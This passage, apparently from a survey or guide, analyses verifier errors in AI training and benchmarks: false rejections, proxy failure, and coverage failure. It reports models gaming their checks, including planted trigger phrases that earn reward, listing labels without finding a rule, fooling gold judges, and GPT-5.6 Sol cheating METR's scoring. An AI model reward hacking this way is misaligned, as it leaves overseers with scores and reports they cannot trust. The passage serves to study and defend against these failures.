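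Xin gives no error rate for a type of input on which a checker never returned a verdict, because a crash on a wrong answer can be mistaken for a correct rejection. The audit ran each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit, and logged crashes and timeouts under their own labels.

Yin and colleagues note that when a verifier catches its own internal error and returns FAIL, it appears to have made a valid decision, even if it never finished the check. Where they could tell missing verdicts from actual rejections, missing verdicts accounted for 0% to 43% of the good solutions that a model's verifiers didn't accept, depending on the model.

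Some verifiers can return "can't tell" as a verdict. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe one that checks the work of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It inspects files, databases and screenshots after the agent finishes, and abstains if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers ran the verifier several times on each phone task and took a majority vote, counting each abstention as a fail, the verifier rejected about 20 successful attempts. When they kept any clear verdict and otherwise abstained, it rejected only two. Somebody still has to review the abstentions, but an abstention at least marks the case as unresolved.

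### Verifiers that reject everything

An overall false-rejection rate of 30% can come mostly from verifiers that reject every output, rather than from each verifier wrongly rejecting about three good outputs in ten. In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks and ran the verifiers on 1,566 good solutions and 3,427 bad ones. The most accepting model's verifiers passed 70.2% of the good solutions, and the least accepting model's passed 21.1%. For the nine models with per-task records, 87.9% to 96.0% of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that failed every solution, good or bad.

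In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 rejected everything, depending on the set-up. About a third were therefore useless, while the rest made few false rejections. An average false-rejection rate doesn't show this split, or how easy the problem is to detect. Testing each verifier on a single known good solution would identify all the useless ones.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers that rejected valid solutions. For eight of them, the agent that wrote the verifier had never seen a good solution pass before handing it over, in some cases because it had used up its allowance of test runs. The other eight had passed their agents' tests, but those tests used only solutions that fit the verifier's mistaken assumption. For example, a verifier for a repair to Matplotlib, a plotting library, prohibited changes to a directory where a legitimate fix might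 go, and the agent had tested it only with fixes located elsewhere. The agent needed to change something the task left open, such as the location of the fix, and check that the solution still passed, rather than run more tests of the same kind.

These 16 cases were chosen to explain failures, so they don't show how common each cause is.

### Benchmarks that fail correct answers

Verifiers for public benchmarks get more scrutiny than most, and they still reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for models to fix. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum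 because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

We should expect a sample of failures to contain many flawed tests. Suppose the verifier from the earlier sections, which accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones, checks a model that is improving.

| Good outputs among 1,000 | Good but rejected | Bad and rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
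| 500 | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| 800 | 40 | 180 | 18.2% |
| 900 | 45 | 90 | 33.3% |
| 980 | 49 | 18 | 73.1% |

As a model improves, false rejections make up a growing share of its recorded failures, from almost none when it is weak to most when it is strong, even though the verifier hasn't changed. A benchmark therefore becomes less informative as models approach the top score, and the last few points may mainly measure how well a model guesses what the tests require. A model that has seen the original fix has an unfair advantage because it can reproduce details that an equally correct independent fix would lack.

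Other audits report totals that mix several kinds of fault, so the totals alone don't show how many correct answers were being rejected. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software work, are broken. A task can be broken because its tests reject correct fixes or because they accept incomplete ones. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

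The tasks that Yin and colleagues excluded from VerifierBench show why the direction of a checker's errors matters. They found confirmed defects in 45 of 267 tasks (17%). In at least 36 of these, the checker could pass bad outputs, usually because it counted skipped tests as passes. Only six had a fault that could clearly fail good outputs: five had the conflicting answer keys, and in one the checker gave opposite verdicts on the same valid solution. The 17% defect rate therefore mostly suggests that the benchmarks overstate models' performance rather than understate it.

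A new verifier can also look inaccurate because the old one is wrong. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, VeriCUA passed 28 attempts that the official evaluator had failed, which gave it a false-acceptance rate of 13.9%. Sun and colleagues say the official evaluator was wrong about roughly 18 of the 28. If so, VeriCUA's real false-acceptance rate was about 5.5%, and the agent had completed at least 49% of the tasks rather than the official 44.3%. They don't explain how they identified these errors, and they have an obvious interest in the result, so the figure of 18 is best treated as provisional.

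A second audit covered 814 recorded attempts from three benchmarks. VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the official label on 81 of them. A model from a different family judged those 81 without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and its judgment was uncertain on the other 10. The disagreements include both false acceptances and false rejections by the benchmarks, and the adjudicator is also an LLM judge that can be wrong.

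### What false rejections cost

The most direct effect of false rejection is wasted work. If a model is right half the time and the verifier never passes a bad output, getting a right answer accepted takes 2.1 attempts on average when the verifier accepts 95% of right answers, and 3.7 when it accepts 53.8%. This calculation assumes that each right answer has an independent chance of passing, which is often false. A checker that wrongly rejects answers in a certain notation will do so every time, and no number of retries will help with a verifier that rejects everything. A model may also abandon a right answer after a rejection and keep changing its output until a wrong one passes.

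False rejections also make models look less capable than they are, and the effect can be largest on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without a reference answer that rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Anyone using such a verifier to test a new model on problems that hard would miss about half of its successes.

In training, a false rejection removes part of the signal the model should learn from. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight responses to a problem, and two are right. If the checker rejects one of the two, training makes that response less likely, along with the six wrong ones. If it rejects both, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rejecting both is more common than it would be if the checker's errors were independent, because responses to one problem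 tend to share a format. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the correlation between a checker's failures within a group of eight was 0.53, although this may partly reflect the difficulty of the problem.

The losses can be moderate. In another study in the survey, a model trained on a rule checker's verdicts scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second verifier corrected the wrong rejections. Models can also learn unintended ways to avoid rejection. One model whose checker rejected answers in English started answering in Chinese.

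Finally, wrong rejections push people to ignore the verifier. In the last row of the table above, an engineer who overrides every rejection would be right 73% of the time, but would also release the 18 bad outputs that the verifier had caught. The alternative is to loosen the check, which can let bad answers through. The numeric tolerance that accepted off-by-one answers in the previous section is the kind of rule meant to avoid rejecting good ones. Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave GPT-6-astra more reasoning effort. On tasks that involve calling tools, its verifiers accepted 63 more good solutions, but they also accepted 128 more bad ones and rejected only three bad ones that they had previously accepted.

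### Is rejection the safe error?

The common advice that a verifier should reject when in doubt, because a false rejection only wastes some time, is partly right. In the training experiment described in the previous section, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same Youden's index, and there is good reason to be strict when an action can't be undone.

But the claim depends on someone trying again, or at least noticing. The software agents in the previous section that had only one attempt resolved fewer issues when a verifier filtered their patches. The claim also depends on bad outputs being common enough to justify losing good ones. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-acceptance rate from 10% to 5% but raises the false-rejection rate from 5% to 15%. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are good, the stricter setting stops 10 more bad outputs and loses 80 more good ones,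 so it is worthwhile only if a bad output does more than eight times as much harm as losing a good one. If only 200 are good, it stops 40 more bad outputs and loses 20 more good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad output does more than half as much harm as losing a good one.

In some uses, false rejection is the more dangerous error. If a test measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a checker that fails successful attacks will make the model look harmless. Researchers who train models disagree about how strict checkers should be. Gupta and Joshi found some advice to prioritise minimising false acceptances and other advice to maximise Youden's index, which weights the two errors equally. Either can be sensible, because the right balance depends on the consequences of each error.

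### Appeals

The remedy specific to false rejection is an appeal, in which a second verifier rechecks outputs that the first one rejected. In the training runs by Cai and colleagues, each answer that the rule checker rejected had a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers that rule checkers miss. For one of their models, TinyV overturned 23% of the rejections it checked in one run and 27% in another.

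Appeals restore some good outputs, and they also provide an estimate of the false-rejection rate. If the second verifier overturns $k$ rejections, a share $q$ of rejections goes to appeal, and the first verifier accepted $A$ outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k/q}{k/q + A}$$

The term $k/q$ scales the overturned rejections up to all rejections. The formula treats every accepted output as good.

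In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, 800 are good. The verifier accepts 780 changes and rejects 220, of which 40 are good. A 10% sample of the rejections contains 22 changes, about 4 good and 18 bad. If the second verifier accepts 80% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, it would be expected to overturn about 5 of the 22, which scales to 50 of the 220. The estimated false rejection rate is then 50 / (50 + 780), or 6.0%, fairly close to the true rate of 5%.

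Appealing all 220 rejections would restore 32 good changes but let through 18 bad ones. The false-rejection rate falls from 5% to 1%, while the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 19%. If only 200 of the 1,000 changes are good, the same appeal restores 8 good changes and 72 bad ones, and the estimated false-rejection rate is 23% instead of 5%. An appeal can only turn a fail into a pass, so it cannot remove a false acceptance, and it works worst when most rejections are correct. It therefore matters how often the second verifier accepts bad outputs, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported this rate for TinyV.

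Appeals have had mixed results in training. When Cai and colleagues simply rewarded answers that won their appeal, three of four models scored lower on average than with the rule checker alone (for example, 39.3% instead of 41.1%), and the fourth gained 0.4 points. TinyV, which appealed every rejection, reported gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues appealed only one rejection in ten, so two identical answers could get different rewards. This may explain part of the difference, but the studies differ in other ways too.

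Cai and colleagues got better results by also using the appeals to estimate the false-rejection rate, $\hat{r}$, and correcting the training for it. They give each accepted answer a weight of $\hat{r}$ and each rejected answer a weight of $\hat{r} - 1$. If the rate is 20%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer nearly always fails, so its average weight is close to −0.8. On average, training therefore has no direct effect on right answers but makes wrong ones less likely, which makes right ones more likely. With this correction, all four models beat the rule-checker baseline by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

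The correction assumes that rejections fall randomly among right answers. It still helped in a test where the false-rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Gupta and Joshi report that it did not help with wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

An appeal needs a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's fault. If both use the same wrong answer key, the second will reject the good output too. A check that crashed should be rerun or repaired before anyone appeals, since it produced no judgement to overturn. Before relying on appeals, it makes sense to test the second verifier on bad outputs that the first correctly rejected, because an appeal would let through any that the second accepts.

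## Proxy failure: the criterion is met but the target is not

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England believed they had found a stable relationship between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates. If it held, the Bank could control the growth of money by changing interest rates. The relationship broke down soon after the Bank came to rely on it. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank on monetary policy, concluded in a 1975 paper that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The economists had estimated the relationship from data on how banks and borrowers behaved under the old rules, and that behaviour changed when the rules did.

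The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the assessment of British universities. ("Target" there means whatever people try to score well on, which is the criterion in the vocabulary used here.)

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone acts on a measure, but a criterion can be met while the target is not, even without that pressure. The billing tests would have passed the faulty change even if the model had hidden the second charge from the invoice by accident, and so would a more careful test of the invoice.

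### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof is the clearest case, because the checking itself is close to faultless. But Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which a person or, often, a language model has translated from the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open problems. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

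Their paper audits five benchmarks that developers use to test AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Some translations leave out part of the problem. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version requires only the inequality. Other translations contain assumptions that contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. To keep every expression defined, Lean also sets 2 divided by 0 to 0 and, among the natural numbers, 2 − 3 to 0, so a formula that looks just like the textbook one can mean something else. In one ProverBench problem, the English text itself gave a wrong general solution to an equation, with two variables swapped, and the Lean version reproduced it.

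Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of the benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total. The number of findings is not a count of faulty problems, because one problem can trigger several findings and many problems appear in more than one version. Most findings are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by something the checker couldn't show to be nonzero. When a language model reviewed the ProverBench warnings in context, it dismissed 35% of them.

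For 398 findings, there is a mechanical proof that something is wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem. These are much firmer evidence, but 208 of them come from ProverBench. That benchmark also accounts for all 199 findings of unproved assumptions in the problem files, so one habit in how it was written probably explains about half of the total. The other twelve versions have 190 proven defects among 9,993 problems, again with duplicates. No tool can prove that a Lean statement fails to say what an English sentence meant, so the number of mistranslations is unknown and could be higher than the number of proven defects.

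The defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects and ran two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. These defects cause false rejections, because a correct solution to the intended problem could not pass. Statements that are too weak cause proxy failures, because a valid proof of an easier theorem counts as a solution. Pass rates fell when the researchers switched from ProofNet to a version in which other researchers had repaired such statements. The two effects partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are right.

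### Random errors and the index J

The flawed Lean statements stay the same however many provers attempt them. Training, however, makes every output that passes more likely in future, whether or not it should have passed. How much harm this does depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose first that they are random. Every bad output has the same chance $a$ of passing and every good output the same chance $r$ of failing, whatever the output contains. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, a good output earns $1 - r$ on average and a bad one earns $a$. The difference between them is

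$$J = (1 - r) - a = 1 - a - r$$

This difference is Youden's index, $J$, which combines the two error rates and equals 1 for a perfect verifier. Cai and colleagues express the same result as a formula, in which the expected reward is $J$ times the true reward, plus $a$. Every output receives the same $a$, so it cancels out when GRPO compares each output with its group's average, leaving the true signal multiplied by $J$.

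Take the verifier from the earlier examples, which accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones, so $J$ is 0.85. If half the responses in a group are good, the average reward is 0.525. Good responses earn 0.425 more than that on average, and bad ones 0.425 less. With a perfect verifier, both gaps would be 0.5. The update therefore points in the right direction but is only 85% as strong. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which depends on the error rates too, so the 85% is approximate.)

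In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) develop this into a theory of training. When $J$ is positive, good outputs get more reward and the model improves, although at $J$ = 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps. When $J$ is zero, the rewards carry no information. When it is negative, bad outputs get more reward and training makes the model worse. They tested the theory in the coding experiment mentioned under false acceptance, where they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

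| J | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning each time. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title, that noise affects the rate of learning but not the final result, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up, and even if they would have, slower learning is a disadvantage for a team with a fixed budget.

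$J$ also doesn't capture everything about random errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions ($J$ = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although its $J$ was higher, at 0.4. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points after training with entirely random rewards, which should have taught it nothing. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems, and another is that a detail of the training algorithm amplified its existing habits.

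### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers usually make errors that depend on what the output contains. For example, a numeric tolerance may be too loose, or a stock phrase may sway a judge. A model can learn to produce the content that triggers such an error. The error is at first an ordinary false acceptance, but once the model can trigger it reliably, the trigger is in effect part of the criterion, and training optimises for it. This is usually called reward hacking, where the model's reward rises while its performance on the intended task stalls or declines.

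Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added chosen errors to the program and trained small models on its verdicts. They also kept the exact checker, so they could compare each model's reward with its true accuracy throughout training.

One of these models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, got 20.6% of the sums right before training and 85.6% after training with the exact checker. When the checker also accepted half of wrong answers at random, the model reached 82.2%. In a separate run, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model ended at 0.6%. When the word was "Certainly" instead, it reached 64.3%.

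The two words had such different effects because the model learned other behavior along with each word. With "Certainly", it began its response with the word and then got most of the arithmetic right. It improved until nearly all its responses passed, after which the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and then made up the program's output, and training reinforced this habit even though it produces wrong answers.

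To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage of output $y$ (how far its reward lies above or below its group's average) according to the exact checker. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

The value is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be right more often than others, and negative if they tend to be wrong. The researchers tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

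| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the first was about twice as common. A common phrase that appears with wrong answers receives enough reward to become dominant, while a rare one tends to disappear as the model learns to answer correctly. Phrases that appear with right answers spread whether they are common or rare, and accuracy levels off.

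An error is also less dangerous when it occurs only some of the time. When "python" triggered acceptance 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the error at all, and training went almost as well as with the exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on the true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the error occurs. A more likely reason is that, at 50%, a wrong answer with "python" received on average only half the reward that a right answer always received.

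All of these errors were planted, but models also exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the response labels the examples correctly, and trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The training reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps. In another study, a model trained against a verifier that scores individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, which means that much of the gain came from wording.

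### What an error rate measured before training predicts

A verifier's error rates depend on the model it checks, and training changes that model. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted answers that were approximately right. The model learned to produce answers that were close but wrong, so the verifier's false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

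A lower initial false-acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. When the researchers accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value, halving the range that passed, the initial rate fell but the trained models did worse. A one-sided tolerance seems to train a model to give answers that are too high or too low.

The index $J$ can fail completely to reflect the danger. The verifier with the "python" trigger never rejected a right answer, so its $J$ was 1 minus its false-acceptance rate and couldn't fall below zero. If its errors had been random, the model would at worst have learned nothing, but it lost nearly all of its initial ability.

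The outcome also depends on the model being trained. When Egashira and colleagues used the same faulty verifier to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python", and training went as it would have without the fault. Nobody could have predicted both results by testing only the verifier.

An initial error rate is still useful because it shows whether the verdicts carry any information about the current model's outputs. A $J$ at or below zero is a good reason not to start training. If the errors are random, or the model can't trigger them, $J$ also gives a rough idea of how much they will slow learning. To anticipate reward hacking, a developer would need to know what feature the wrongly accepted outputs share, how often the model already produces it, and whether it goes with right or wrong answers. A sample of outputs with trustworthy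 labels could answer the last two questions. Identifying the shared feature is harder, and Egashira and colleagues could skip that step because they had planted the errors themselves.

Models don't exploit every imperfect criterion. The weak tests in Zhang's study of MBPP raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The amount of undeserved reward didn't grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi class such faults as errors tied to particular inputs. Each weak test suite accepted wrong programs for its own problem, so no single habit would pass every suite. The training reward still overstated the model's performance by about eight points, but the model didn't get worse. In another experiment in the survey, where models could overwrite the program that tested them, only two of eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

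### One model, three time horizons

A model can also meet a criterion but miss the target when nobody is training it on the task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered this in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of many different lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

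GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs by satisfying the scoring without doing the task as intended. Its estimated time horizon depends on how those runs are counted. It is 11.3 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

None of the three ways to handle runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them all as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the other runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes treats the criterion as if it were the target, which is hard to defend as a measure of ability but would make more sense for measuring how often the scoring can be satisfied by any means.

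The estimates differ so much partly because a time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of the model's success rate falls to one half. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve must be extended far beyond them, and a few reclassified runs can move that point a long way. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not consider the June figures robust. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having detected the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success under all three treatments.

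### Why the training record doesn't expose accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) that the training record is in general not enough to detect reward hacking, even if it contains every prompt, response, verdict and update. A developer therefore cannot in general rely on signs in the record, such as a sudden jump in reward.

The argument compares a situation in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on the verdicts, so both situations produce the same records with the same probabilities. A monitor that reads only the record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

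Even if you know that some accepted responses are errors, you can't tell from the record which ones. An adjustment based on the record alone therefore can't be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. If the correct responses and the errors swapped places, the record would look the same, and the adjustment would suppress the wrong group. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't make the two cases easier to tell apart.

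The proofs assume that the verifier stays fixed during training, that it never rejects a correct response, and that the monitor has no other information about what is correct. The last assumption matters most in practice. Someone who reads the responses and knows arithmetic can see that a sum is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. The result rules out a guarantee that works for every possible pattern of errors, though a monitor that knows something about the task could still make good guesses.

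Moya and colleagues also show how reward can rise while performance falls. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of responses that are correct is $p(1 - q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 90% while $q$ rises from 10% to 60%, reward goes up but correct responses fall from 45% to 36%. In a simplified simulation, correctness fell throughout when $q$ started at 50%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and rose throughout when it started at 10%.

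Their remedy audits particular accepted responses to find out whether they are correct, then adds a correction to the training update that makes the audited errors less likely. The correction omits any component that would change the overall acceptance rate, to a first approximation. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, the probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses.

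The theorem behind this method assumes exact updates, known as gradient flow, rather than the noisy steps of real training. It also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward. The evidence that partial audits suffice comes from an experiment that trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. This is a coverage failure by the sorting questions in the first section, but the theory applies to accepted errors of any origin. Without audits, the trained model passed the verifier on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

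This is an impressive recovery from little extra information, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had made one kind of error common from the start, so even a quarter of the responses contained many examples of it, and the audits were always right. If a model makes many kinds of error, each rare, a partial audit could miss most of them.

### Measuring the target separately

The most direct remedy for proxy failure is a second measure that is closer to the target, even if it is too slow or expensive to use on every output. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a trusted reward alongside the training reward. If both rise, the criterion probably still tracks the target. If only the training reward rises, more training is unlikely to help.

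Occasionally using the better measure in training can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten undid most of the damage in the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the exact verifier's steps.

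Another option is to keep some criteria out of training. The model gets no reward for meeting these hidden criteria, so training does not directly teach it to exploit them. This protection weakens if the team uses the hidden criteria to choose between models. A team that trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best hidden score is optimising for that score, although less intensively than training would.

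A hidden criterion also has to differ from the visible one in a way that stops the same exploit from satisfying both. In one study in the survey, researchers trained models against LLM judges that reason before they decide, and measured the results with a separate "gold" judge. The models learned to write responses that fooled the gold judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. On the benchmark for inferring rules, a checker that used equivalent versions of each problem worked better. It kept the training reward and the true reward almost equal, because a list of labels for one version is useless for another.

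### Reviewing the specification

Some proxy failures are visible before anyone runs the check, because the criterion plainly differs from the target. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest reviewing formal problems in stages. Automatic tools would first look for known traps, such as division by a number that might be zero. A language model would then compare each Lean statement with the original problem, and people would make the final decision.

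The language model is only a coarse filter. On 92 problems with known labels, each checked for six kinds of error, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. It was much better at spotting wrong definitions than subtle mistranslations. Its review would still save work if people needed to read only the flagged problems, but with about three false alarms for every real error, they would probably start to skim.

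Human reviewers make mistakes too. One of the audit's examples is a theorem about linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. The paper calls this condition essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because the required subspace still exists under the standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. The Lean version is therefore more general, and a proof of it still solves the original problem. A difference between the specification and the source isn't always a defect, and deciding whether it is can take as much expertise as solving the problem.

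An unexpectedly easy success is a good reason to recheck the specification, as the Erdős problem showed. Outside mathematics too, if a model suddenly passes a test it has failed for months, somebody should read what it did before accepting the result.

### Why more verifiers don't help

Adding verifiers that apply the same criterion can't correct a proxy failure. If an output meets the criterion, every verifier that works properly will accept it. A second proof checker would confirm the proof of a mistranslated theorem, and rerunning the 40 billing tests on another machine would produce 40 more passes. Extra verifiers can only catch errors in applying the criterion.

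Improving the verifier has the same limit. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on medical questions, with an LLM judge scoring each answer against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, so it was applying the rubric much more reliably. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out things that made the original answers better.

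Another verifier helps against this failure only if it tests something other than the original criterion. For the billing program, it could compare the invoices with the payment company's record of the amount charged to each card.

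## Coverage failure: what was never examined

Comparing the billing program's invoices with the payment company's records would expose a hidden second charge, but only for the customers included in the comparison. If the program double-charges only customers abroad and the comparison leaves them out, the fault goes undetected even though the criterion is right and correctly applied.

Coverage failure can happen because a verifier examines only part of an output, such as five of the eighty claims in a report. A verifier can also examine the whole output but under too few conditions, such as when no test issues a refund. Some outputs never reach a verifier, often because people keep using a system for years after the last round of testing.

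### What a partial check is worth

Suppose a report makes $n$ claims, of which $f$ are false. A reviewer picks $b$ claims at random, judges each one correctly, and passes the report if all of them are true. A report with errors passes if every claim the reviewer picks happens to be one of the $n-f$ true ones. The chance of that is the number of ways to pick $b$ true claims, divided by the number of ways to pick any $b$ claims:

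$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

With two false claims and five checks, $q$ is the chance that the reviewer picks neither false claim. This is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, in a report of 10 claims, and 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%, in a report of 80.

A reviewer's trust in a report that passes should also depend on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they thought the report was equally likely to have no errors or exactly two. A report with no errors always passes, and one with two errors passes with probability $q$, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that a passing report has no errors is $1/(1+q)$.

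| Claims in the report | Share checked | Chance that a report with two errors passes | Share of all reports that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 25% | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 94% | 53% |

The check barely raises confidence in the longest report above the initial 50%. Yet long reports pass far more often than short ones, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would think quality was improving as reports got longer.

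Bańka and Chudziak (2026) presented this analysis in *More Claims, Less Evidence* and also ran it as an experiment. They assembled artificial reports from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of factual claims labelled by whether the evidence supports them. For each setting, they built 1,000 reports of each type and simulated 20 random checks per report. On FEVEROUS, increasing the number of claims from 10 to 80 raised the chance that a report with two errors passed from 22.0% to 88.0%, and lowered confidence after a pass from 82.0% to 53.2%. The FEVER results were almost identical.

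Such close agreement is expected, because a computer picked the claims at random and the labels served as an error-free verifier. The experiments therefore mainly confirm the arithmetic. They don't show how well a person would check a real report, where errors may cluster, some claims matter more than others, and the reviewer makes mistakes.

The decline is also much smaller if the number of errors grows in proportion to the report's length. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, confidence after a pass fell only from about 82% to 76%. Five checks are quite good at detecting a generally careless report but poor at detecting two isolated errors in otherwise good work.

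To be at least 80% confident after a pass, the reviewer must check 5 claims in a 10-claim report or 40 in an 80-claim report. For 90% confidence, the reviewer must check 7 or 53, respectively. If a bad report does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even rule from the section on false acceptance requires 80% confidence. Five checks are then enough for the 10-claim report but not for the 20-claim one.

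The even starting odds are the least realistic part of this, because a longer report has more chances to go wrong. Suppose instead that each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false. Then 82% of 10-claim reports have no errors, but only 20% of 80-claim reports do. Finding five true claims rules out errors in those five and says nothing about the others, so the figures rise only to 90% and 22%. (If nobody knows the error rate, the five results are also weak evidence about it, which is a matter for sampling.)

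### Tests that don't reach the fault

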